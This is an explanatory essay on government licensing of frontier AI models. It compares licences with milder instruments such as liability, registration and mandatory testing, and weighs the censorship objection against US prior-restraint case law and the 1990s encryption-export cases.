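# Licensing frontier AI models: the prior-restraint and permissionless-innovation objections

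## What would it mean to license a frontier AI model?

A licence for frontier AI would be a government permit that a developer must legally hold before training, or before releasing, one of the most capable AI models. Governments control new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors in this way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an AI licensing agency in May 2023. The argument resumed in 2026, when officials in Washington restricted the release of new models although there was no licensing statute. Supporters consider such a permit ordinary safety law, while opponents object that it is censorship or that it slows invention.

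### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most begin as language models. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of guesses, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the next guesses are slightly better. Training can take months and is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American firms at that level. Running the finished model costs far less. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, which makes the weights a target for theft.

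A developer can release a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers then use the model through a chat window or a programming interface, and the company can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Researchers and small firms gain a great deal from this, but nobody can recall the copies. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Revoking a license can therefore take a model on a company's servers out of use, but it cannot remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

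A licensing law also has to identify the models that need a licence. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a first approximation, perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model at the time, and a vetoed California bill of 2024 used the same figure. The threshold is a rough proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and they argue that the proxy is getting worse. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed part of its ability to extra computation while it worked on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell outside the California definition but still beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.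 Training computation is also awkward to count, because someone must decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to companies, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### From liability to licence

Governments have plenty of ways to control a product without requiring a permit. Eight instruments, in rough order of strictness, compare as follows.

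| Instrument | Who must act | When | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | The injured party, or a public prosecutor, goes to court | After the harm | The model stays available; private victims can still sue |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes or reports specified facts | Around release, then at intervals | The developer goes ahead |
| Registration | The developer files details with an agency | Usually before the activity starts | The filing is enough, and the developer goes ahead |
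| Outside audit | The developer opens its models or procedures to an independent auditor | Before release or at intervals | The developer goes ahead once the auditor has done the work |
| Mandatory testing | The developer runs the tests that the law requires | Before release | The developer tests, then releases when it likes |
| Court order blocking a model | The government brings a case and persuades a judge | Before or after release | The model goes out, or stays out |
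| Licence to release | The developer applies and an official approves | Before release | The model stays off the market |
| Licence to train | The developer applies and an official approves | Before the training run | Nobody may train the model |

Licensing differs from milder instruments in what happens when the regulator does nothing. The developer remains free to proceed under any of those instruments, up to and including the court order, but cannot proceed without a licence where one is required. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a licence as authorising something that the law otherwise prohibits. Tom Wheeler, who once ran the US Federal Communications Commission's very large radio-spectrum licensing programme, calls a licence an "act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024).

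Registration is the policy tool most easily confused with licensing, because a law can forbid a company to operate until it has registered. Anyone who agrees to act as the agent of a foreign government in the United States must register with the Justice Department within ten days, may not start work before registering, and risks up to five years in prison for breaking these rules. But the agent only has to file and doesn't need the department's approval. Guha and colleagues describe registration as closer to ticking a box, and they also show that it may have little effect when officials don't enforce it. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of the trials broke the reporting rules, and although late sponsors faced possible penalties of thousands of dollars, the responsible agencies were reluctant to punish them. If the trials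 had needed licenses, the same inaction would have left them blocked while they waited for approval.

The name of a legal requirement doesn't reliably show whether it is a license. American law speaks of "registering" a pesticide, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the product's costs and benefits before allowing it on the market. Guha and colleagues cite this as an example of registration that works as licensing. A law can also require developers to test a model without requiring approval to release it, even though mandatory testing sounds like drug approval. Wheeler cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which provided for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find what a model can do wrong) without requiring a license.

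A court order comes closest to a licence, since it can also block a model's release before anyone is harmed. But the government has to start the case and bring evidence to a judge, whereas a licence applicant has to bring evidence to the government. A legislature could soften a licence by treating an application as approved if officials don't respond within, say, thirty days. Officials would then have to act before the deadline to stop a model, so the scheme would work more like a waiting period with a veto.

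A licence is not necessarily the most expensive instrument for the developer. A cheap permit that arrives in a week may burden a company less than the threat of ruinous damages, and Guha and colleagues note that a disclosure duty can cost so much that it works as a licensing scheme or a ban. The order of strictness above is based on who has the power to say no, not on cost, and a critic may object to that power without objecting to the cost, or the reverse.

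Licences have different conditions. England's Parliament required them for alehouses in 1552 to curb disorder, and a modern licence to practise law depends on the applicant's training and character. AI proposals usually involve approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that show it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) gives this definition and takes the US drug and aviation agencies as its models.

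### Permission to release and permission to train

Discussions of licensing at two stages usually start from the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Its two dozen contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would themselves have needed the licences. The paper starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and users may find them only after release; safeguards against misuse can fail; and models spread through publication, copying or theft. A penalty after the fact comes late in all three cases, so the paper considers requiring permission in advance.

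With a deployment licence, a developer would need approval before making a new frontier model widely available. To get and keep the licence, it would have to show that it met a set of safety standards: tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, release rules based on the risks found, and monitoring after release. The standards could allow a model to be released with restrictions. For example, if a model could help design vaccines but could also, without safeguards, help a user predict dangerous pathogens, the developer might release it only with identity checks on customers and limits on further training. If the risks were severe and nobody could reduce them with enough confidence, the developer could not release the model.

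Any licensing scheme has to account for updates, because developers change their models all the time to fix faults or add abilities. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again. Requiring an application for every update would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring one for only a few could let a licensed model become very different from the one officials examined.

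A development licence would apply earlier, before training. Anderljung and colleagues offer it as a possible addition, for four reasons:

- Someone can steal or leak the weights before release, so a check at the point of release may come after the damage.
- Companies use new models internally and try them on hired testers and small groups of customers, and the line between developing and deploying blurs.
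- A company may never release a model at all and may use it instead to invent things that it then sells.
- A regulator who sees models in development learns about the technology sooner and can adjust the rules.

To get the licence, a developer might have to show that it could protect the weights from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each training run. According to the paper, permission is required less often at this stage than before a sale, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States must register with the government, pass security checks and admit inspectors.

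Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has criticised controls on releasing models. In remarks carried by Encode, an advocacy group, she said that many of the most worrying risks come from what companies do with their models internally. Barriers to release would not address those risks, she argued, and would lengthen the time in which the public and independent experts have no access. Her point about internal use is also the best argument for licensing development rather than release. But before training there is no finished model to test, so an official would have to judge the developer's security and working habits, whereas a drug regulator can examine trial results.

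The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" describes licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, where other rules appear inadequate. It says that licensing the systems of that year might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also warns that licensing could fix rules in place too early and favor established companies over newcomers.

### Censorship, the freedom to build, and hazard

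The censorship objection is based on what a model produces. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls AI models information products, closer to software, publishing or speech than to medicines. American law punishes fraud or defamation after publication and has long rejected official approval beforehand. A prior restraint is an order or permit rule that stops expression before it occurs, and US courts treat such restraints with particular suspicion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also warns of a political danger, that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including over what its models may output. That danger would remain even if a court decided that model weights are not speech.

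Other critics defend permissionless innovation, the principle that the law allows new technology by default and deals with harms when they appear. Castro points out that developers often release new models months apart, whereas he estimates that the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI or Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a start-up can. Wheeler's essay for Brookings makes a similar point about the airwaves, where licences enriched the companies that held them. He still supports regulation, and wants a federal AI agency that enforces standards for everyone without issuing licences.

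Supporters answer that societies already license activities that can kill many people at once. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing, along with banking as another high-risk industry, and see no reason to exempt AI if models come to pose dangers on that scale. Requiring permission also changes a company's incentives. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak observe that a drug company cannot enter the market without satisfying the regulator, while rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine annual expense. Even specialists in drug regulation have doubts about the comparison. Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that a simple form of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly.

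People on both sides also use the word "licensing" for rules that require no permit. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the White House's voluntary testing of frontier models "a licensing system in disguise", arguing that companies that stayed away could expect retaliation. The text of the executive order disclaims any licensing. A bill or order creates a licensing system if it forbids training or release until an official agrees. If it does not, but developers wait for approval anyway because they fear what officials can do to them with other powers, the result is de facto licensing. A duty to publish safety reports, with a fine for failing to publish, is neither, even when its opponents call it a licence.

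## What makes a licence a prior restraint on speech?

American judges distrust licences for expression largely because of how England once licensed printing. For much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, nobody in England could lawfully print a book until an official had approved it. The Crown enforced this through the court of Star Chamber, which Parliament abolished in 1641. Many pamphlets then appeared from every side of the dispute that became the Civil War, and in June 1643 Parliament revived licensing under its own control. Its Licensing Order forbade anyone to print a book or pamphlet without the approval of Parliament's licensers and an entry in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The Company's officers could search for unlicensed presses, seize them and arrest the people who ran them.

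John Milton replied in November 1644 with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet addressed to Parliament, which he published without a licence. He argued that people become virtuous and well informed by meeting error and rejecting it, which they can't do if a censor has already removed it. He also had practical objections. Licensing would fail, he thought, because a royalist newsbook was still reaching London despite the Order, and a Parliament serious about controlling opinion would have to license songs and dances as well. Anyone learned enough to judge books would hate reading piles of manuscripts for a living, so the job would go to the ignorant or the greedy. An author who thought of an improvement while the book was being printed would have to go back to the licenser for permission to include it, perhaps many times. Guha and colleagues raise a version of this last problem when they ask how large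 an update to an AI model should require a new licence.

Milton objected to requiring permission before publication, but he did not oppose all legal limits on the press. He accepted that the state could burn a harmful book and punish the people behind it after publication, and he would not have tolerated Catholic books. In 1651 he took on licensing work himself, for a government newsbook.

After the monarchy returned, England's Printing Act of 1662 gave licensing a new legal basis. Every work had to go to an official before printing, and he could suppress whatever he found heretical, seditious, schismatical or merely "offensive". In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court described that system as the core abuse the First Amendment was aimed at. The House of Commons let the Act lapse in 1695, mostly because it resented the Stationers' monopoly, the searches of houses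 and the delays to imported books. Licensing never came back, and by 1769 the jurist William Blackstone could present its absence as a principle. He wrote in his *Commentaries* that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", though a writer who published something illegal had to "take the consequence of his own temerity".

Freedom from prior restraint alone protects little, because a government could let printers publish and then jail them for harmless pamphlets. American lawyers made this point early on, and the First Amendment now limits punishment too. Blackstone's distinction still matters because a government has to justify stopping speech in advance far more fully than punishing it later.

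### A scandal sheet and a film censor

The first major US case concerned a court order rather than a licence. A Minnesota law of 1925 let officials ask a court to shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927, the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis published nine issues claiming that a Jewish gangster ran the city's gambling and bootlegging, and that the police chief was in league with gangsters. The county attorney, one of the paper's targets, obtained an order in November that stopped publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to such charges against officials. The justices judged the law by its effect rather than by the form of the proceeding. A publisher could avoid suppression only by convincing a judge that his charges were true and that he had good motives for printing them.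 If he lost and then printed more of the same, he risked jail for contempt. The justices called this "the essence of censorship" and pointed out that the officials could still sue for libel.

The Court also named some exceptions. A government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and it could act against obscenity or incitement to violence. Anyone defending a restraint today has to show that the case resembles one of these exceptions.

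In 1961 the Court rejected the argument that a city may never require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but it did not rule on how the censors must proceed. It took up that question in 1965 in a case from Maryland, which required exhibitors to submit every film except newsreels to a State Board of Censors. Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland* recounts that Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, tested the law by refusing to submit an unobjectionable French film. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the Board would have licensed the film. He could still challenge the whole scheme, because a person may challenge a licensing law even if they would have been granted a licence.

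The justices did not forbid film licensing. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), held that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance only under three procedural safeguards:

- The censor must carry the burden of proving that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
- The censor must, "within a specified brief period, either issue a license or go to court" to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court's final ruling may only preserve the status quo, for "the shortest fixed period compatible with sound judicial resolution".
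- The procedure must assure "a prompt final judicial decision".

Maryland's law failed on every count. It set the Board no deadline, it left the exhibitor to start the lawsuit and prove his case, and a banned film stayed banned for as long as the courts took. The opinion cited as a model a New York procedure for obscene books, which required a hearing one day after the parties had joined issue and a ruling within two days of the end of the hearing. The Court declined to set a number of days for films, but three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, it rejected a Chicago ordinance whose administrative stage took 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court. In both cases, Justices Black and Douglas took the view that no censor was acceptable, even one who decided quickly.

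### Why permission is worse than punishment

The opinion in *Freedman* contains an argument about institutions for why a licence should be harder to defend than a prison sentence. The reason isn't obvious, since a cautious publisher might even prefer a licence, which settles the matter before anyone risks jail. Most of the argument in *Freedman* would apply to any office that reviews expression.

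Part of the problem is that censors have an incentive to censor, since that is their job, whereas judges have other work and belong to an independent branch of government. Maryland's highest court had reversed the Board's decision to ban a film in all three reported cases. Exhibitors presumably appealed the bans that looked weakest, so these cases are little evidence of the Board's ordinary error rate. They do show that full-time censors could repeatedly get the law wrong in favour of banning.

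Delay is a separate problem, because under a licence an official can stop speech by doing nothing. In the one Maryland appeal with a recorded timetable, the first court decision took four months and the film was finally cleared after six. An exhibitor with little money in any one film would usually give up well before that, and the censor's decision would become final without a judge reviewing it. If the state has to prosecute instead, the film runs while the state prepares its case, and the state must persuade a court before it can punish anyone.

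Under licensing, nobody can count the government's mistakes, because the public never sees the speech that was stopped. After a prosecution, people can read the pamphlet and decide whether the government was right. They can't read a work that was refused a licence, and an author who expects a refusal may never write one. A regulator who wrongly held back an AI model would benefit less from the public's ignorance, because the company would know what its model could do and would have every reason to complain.

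### Two national security cases

Maryland's censors were looking for obscenity, which the Constitution does not protect. Governments more often want to stop protected speech because they consider it dangerous. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan noted that *Freedman* allowed short restraints only because obscenity falls outside the First Amendment. Good procedure therefore doesn't by itself entitle the government to suppress protected speech.

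In June 1971, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the Nixon administration asked the courts for injunctions. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), seventeen days after the first article. The Court's opinion, barely a page long, held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden". The justices gave their reasoning in separate opinions, and lawyers usually take the test from Justice Stewart's. He believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice White was confident that publication would do substantial damage but still voted against the injunctions, "at least in the absence of"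 a law from Congress authorising such restraints. He added that the government might yet prosecute the newspapers.

Eight years after the Pentagon Papers case, a federal judge allowed a prior restraint. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. When the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details, the Department replied that the article contained secret data and went to court. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin enjoined publication of the technical passages. Judge Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb takes a large industry and a team of scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He distinguished the Pentagon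 Papers, which were historical, and relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to disclose weapons data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States. His main argument was that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom but could be corrected by a later court, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

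People who want to control dangerous AI models make almost the same argument, but the ruling supports them less than the quotation suggests. It binds no other court, and no appeals court decided whether it was right. While the case was pending, a newspaper printed a letter containing the material. The government then dropped the case, and according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* the magazine ran the article in November 1979. The harm Judge Warren considered was also unusually well understood, since everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb did. If judges could apply the asymmetry he described to any disaster somebody can imagine, it would justify a great many restraints. Justice Brennan had warned in 1971 against restraints based on "surmise or conjecture", and an official's prediction of what an untested model will do could face the same objection.

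### Permits that ignore the message

A licence can affect speech without being a forbidden prior restraint. Courts allow cities to require a permit for a thousand-person march through the city centre. Broadcasters need federal licences, and a newspaper needs planning permission to build a printing plant. Three later cases explain how an ordinary permit differs from film censorship.

Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor decide who could place newspaper vending racks on public property. He had to give reasons for a refusal, but the ordinance did not limit those reasons, and he could attach any terms he considered necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled four to three for the newspaper, although it had never applied for a permit. Because permits lasted a year, a newspaper might soften its coverage of the mayor to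 secure renewal, and no court could detect the articles it decided not to print. A mayor who punished a hostile paper could also invent an acceptable reason afterwards. The majority confined its rule to permits closely connected with expression, noting that building permits are rarely useful for censorship. A developer of frontier models would have to return to the same agency with every new model, so its position would be closer to the newspaper's than to a builder's, provided that a court sees a model as connected with expression.

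*FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990) concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, including bookshops and cinemas. The police chief had thirty days to approve an application, but health, fire and building inspectors had to sign off first, and they had no deadline. Six justices found this unconstitutional but disagreed about which *Freedman* safeguards applied. Justice O'Connor, writing for three of them, required a deadline and prompt access to a court, but did not require the city to go to court and prove its case. The other three wanted every *Freedman* safeguard. O'Connor reasoned that Dallas was reviewing applicants' general qualifications rather than the content of their books or films. She also thought that an exhibitor may abandon a single film, but someone whose whole business depends on a licence will probably sue. On that reasoning, an AI company with billions of dollars invested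 in a model would need less procedural help than a cinema owner, though a university group with an open-weight model might need just as much.

Chicago required a permit for any park event of more than fifty people. Organisers of rallies for legalising marijuana received some permits and not others, and they argued that the city had to go to court whenever it refused one. In *Thomas* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Picnickers and soccer players needed the same permit, and none of the thirteen grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. The rule was content-neutral, meaning that it applied whatever the message, and such a rule for a public park does not need the *Freedman* safeguards. The reasons for those safeguards mostly did not apply, because an official who never reads the message is less likely to overestimate its dangers. The city also needs a way to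 prevent two rallies from booking the same space.

The Court still required content-neutral permit rules to have standards clear enough to guide the official and to allow effective court review. Chicago's rules met this test because the grounds for refusing a permit were "reasonably specific and objective", and the city had to answer applications within 28 days and explain any refusal. Two years later, in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts*, the Court added that ordinary court procedure is normally prompt enough when a city licenses adult businesses by neutral criteria.

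### How good a reason the government needs

A rule needs a sufficient reason as well as proper procedure, and the standard courts apply depends on the kind of rule. A content-based rule, which singles out a subject or an opinion, faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and most such rules fail this test. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) illustrates the difference with public service announcements. A state ban on cannabis imagery in the announcements would regulate content, while a ban on all televised announcements after ten at night would regulate only their timing.

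A related test covers conduct that carries a message. David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him for destroying it. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and set four conditions for a law that restricts expression only as a side effect of regulating conduct:

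- The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule.
- The rule must further an important or substantial interest.
- That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression.
- The side effect on expression must be no greater than the interest requires.

O'Brien lost because the draft system needed the cards, and the government would have had the same need if he had burned his in private for warmth. The fourth condition is milder than it sounds, since the Court has said the government need not choose the least restrictive rule available. The third condition matters most, because if officials object to an act for what it communicates, the test no longer applies and the rule faces strict scrutiny.

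### Two questions for an AI licence

Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, apply this scheme to AI policies. If the government classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, they expect courts to treat that as a classic prior restraint and require proof of the direct, immediate and irreparable harm described in Stewart's opinion. They class a licence to release a model as an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend if the procedure is sound. They go slightly too far in saying that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards, because *Thomas* still requires clear standards and court review. But they are right that calling a policy a prior restraint leaves most of the legal case undecided.

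Whether a licence is a prior restraint on speech depends first on whether the licensed thing is speech. If a model is legally a machine, the government may license it much as it licenses aircraft, and none of the cases above prevents this. Lower courts faced a similar problem over encryption software in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on model weights.

If a court does find speech, the licence's validity will depend on how much discretion the official has, especially whether he must judge what the model says. Mark and Scher hope that much safety testing will count as content-neutral, since it looks for behaviour such as deception or seeking power. They concede that a rule against instructions for biological weapons probably depends on content, but think it could survive strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed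 Congress to forbid even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. The case supports them on the strength of the government's interest, but it helps less with licensing because the law in *Holder* was a criminal prohibition and did not require anyone to submit speech for approval.

The wording of a safety standard may not show whether a licensing decision depends on the content of speech. The Supreme Court accepted "unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of people in the park as one of Chicago's thirteen grounds for refusing a park permit, and a statute could let an AI regulator refuse a licence in nearly the same words. But a park official can judge whether a crowd is too big for a lawn without knowing what the speakers will say, while an official who refuses to license a model because its answers explain how to culture a pathogen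 is basing the refusal on their content.

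## Did the 1990s encryption cases put software beyond licensing?

The US State Department once listed encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and body armour, so nobody could lawfully send it abroad without a licence. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for most of its history its main users were soldiers and diplomats. The licence requirement applied to publishing as well as selling. EPIC, a privacy group, explained in a court brief that publishing a listed item without a licence risked seizure and prosecution. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years after his free program for encrypting email spread over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

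In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement. Under its rules, posting encryption source code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it. Printed source code was exempt, but the same text on a floppy disk needed a licence. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had ninety days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal the decision to a court.

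The export rules were mainly meant to protect the government's ability to eavesdrop. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and its deputy director told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets keep information from the United States. The rules didn't restrict encryption at home, so in April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones. The chip encrypted calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of its key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials hoped that government purchases and easier export would make it the standard. Few customers ever wanted it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could get the chip to encrypt a call without giving the police a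 usable key.

The idea of trading export permission for access outlived the chip. In autumn 1996 the administration offered companies two years of easier exports of somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to develop products whose keys the authorities could recover. That offer is a precedent for the James Madison Institute's warning that officials with power over an AI company's revenue could extract concessions.

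### The lawsuits

The rule for printed matter produced an odd result for Philip Karn, a software engineer. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for encryption methods. Officials said within three weeks that he could. He then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and they classed it as a munition. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the munitions label. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but applied the lenient test from the draft-card case because he thought the government was concerned only with what the diskette would do in a computer. Karn objected that the same methods were already available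 abroad, but the judge declined to second-guess the President on foreign policy. An appeals court returned the case to the district court in 1997, after the rules had changed.

Daniel Bernstein did better. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and he wanted to publish a paper about it, two programs in source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all of them, and dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued in February 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* traces what followed. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel became the first judge to rule that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that licensing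 such speech was an unlawful prior restraint. After encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge that department's new rules too. In August 1997 Judge Patel found those rules unconstitutional as well, because they singled out encryption from other software. She suspended her order while the government appealed.

Source code is the text that programmers write and read. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can execute. The distinction mattered in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. The government replied that source code, unlike an equation, can control a machine without conveying anything to its user. She answered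 that no computer can run source code until someone compiles it, and that speech does not lose its protection because it has a small amount of function. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could license spoken words once computers could respond to them. Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, could not encrypt anything in the form he submitted because he had left out a component.

After deciding that the code was expression, Judge Fletcher ruled against the licensing rules because they plainly lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The national security and foreign policy standard barely limited officials, the President could delay a decision indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. But she called her holding narrow. She gave no opinion on object code, and wrote of software in general that "much of it surely is not" expressive. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people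 export encryption code for its function, and that Bernstein should have challenged only the application of the rules to his own academic work. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but acknowledged Nelson's point and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he had no standing to sue because he could not show the kind of injury that a court requires.

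Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence, but that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code without one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange, but the government would have to show harms that were "real, not merely conjectural". The court did not apply that test to the licence requirement because the rules had changed since the argument, and it sent the case back to a lower court.

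### What code does when it runs

Courts examined the functional side of code most fully in a copyright case. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two collaborators extracted the keys from a DVD player and wrote a program, DeCSS, that unlocked the discs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put the program on his website, as did hundreds of others. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 statute that forbids trafficking in such tools.

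In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code could be speech and noted that experienced programmers can often read even object code. But it rejected Corley's comparison of code with blueprints and recipes. A blueprint has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act, while a program can do its work after one click. The court allowed the government to regulate that capacity and upheld the ban on posting DeCSS as a content-neutral rule. It also discussed its earlier decision on Recurrence, a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had urged customers to obey the program without thinking, and the court had let regulators require the sellers to register. For a government that wants to license AI, the Recurrence decision is a more useful precedent than anything in the encryption cases, at least where a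 customer lets a model act without checking its work.

Export licensing of files on the internet outlasted the encryption dispute, and the munitions rules returned to court over files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted designs for a plastic pistol, and the State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether it needed a licence. The group sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one to leave the restriction in place during the lawsuit, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that files released on the internet would stay there permanently, while Defense Distributed's loss would be only temporary if it won later. Judge Warren had reasoned in much the same way when he ruled against *The Progressive*. The dissenting judge relied on *Corley*, as Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment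 Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The government settled in 2018, several states went to court to stop the release, and a 2020 Commerce Department rule required a licence to post gun files ready to load into a printer.

### "Code is speech"

The courts decided less in these cases than programmers and civil-liberties groups suggested with their slogan "code is speech". *Junger* and *Corley* establish, in the regions those courts cover, that code can carry ideas between people and that the First Amendment gives it some protection when it does. Neither decision struck down a licence. The one appellate opinion that did, in *Bernstein*, has no legal force, although other judges have cited it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the sound part of *Bernstein* is only that being code does not prevent something from being speech. A court still has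 to ask whether the government is regulating the ideas the code expresses or what the code does.

Orin Kerr, another law professor, attacked the reasoning in *Junger* with the example of a padlock. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, so a padlock is also an expressive means of exchanging information about padlocks, and by that standard every object is speech. Kerr's objection seriously weakens the Sixth Circuit's one-sentence test. It has less force against *Bernstein*, where expert witnesses had described how cryptographers publish source code so that colleagues can check their methods, and the government offered nothing to rebut them.

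Even if the Ninth Circuit had never withdrawn its opinion, Congress could have repaired most of the faults Judge Fletcher found. A statute could list specific grounds for refusal, set deadlines that nobody can extend, and give applicants prompt access to a court. Fletcher did not decide whether the encryption rules were content-based or content-neutral, so a court reviewing a better-drafted law would have faced that question next.

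### Why the government gave way

Under the rules of January 2000, an author could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if he sent the Commerce Department a copy or the web address, a requirement close to registration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits his lawsuit with changing the regulations. The lawsuit probably added pressure, since the White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after the government lost in the Ninth Circuit and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling.

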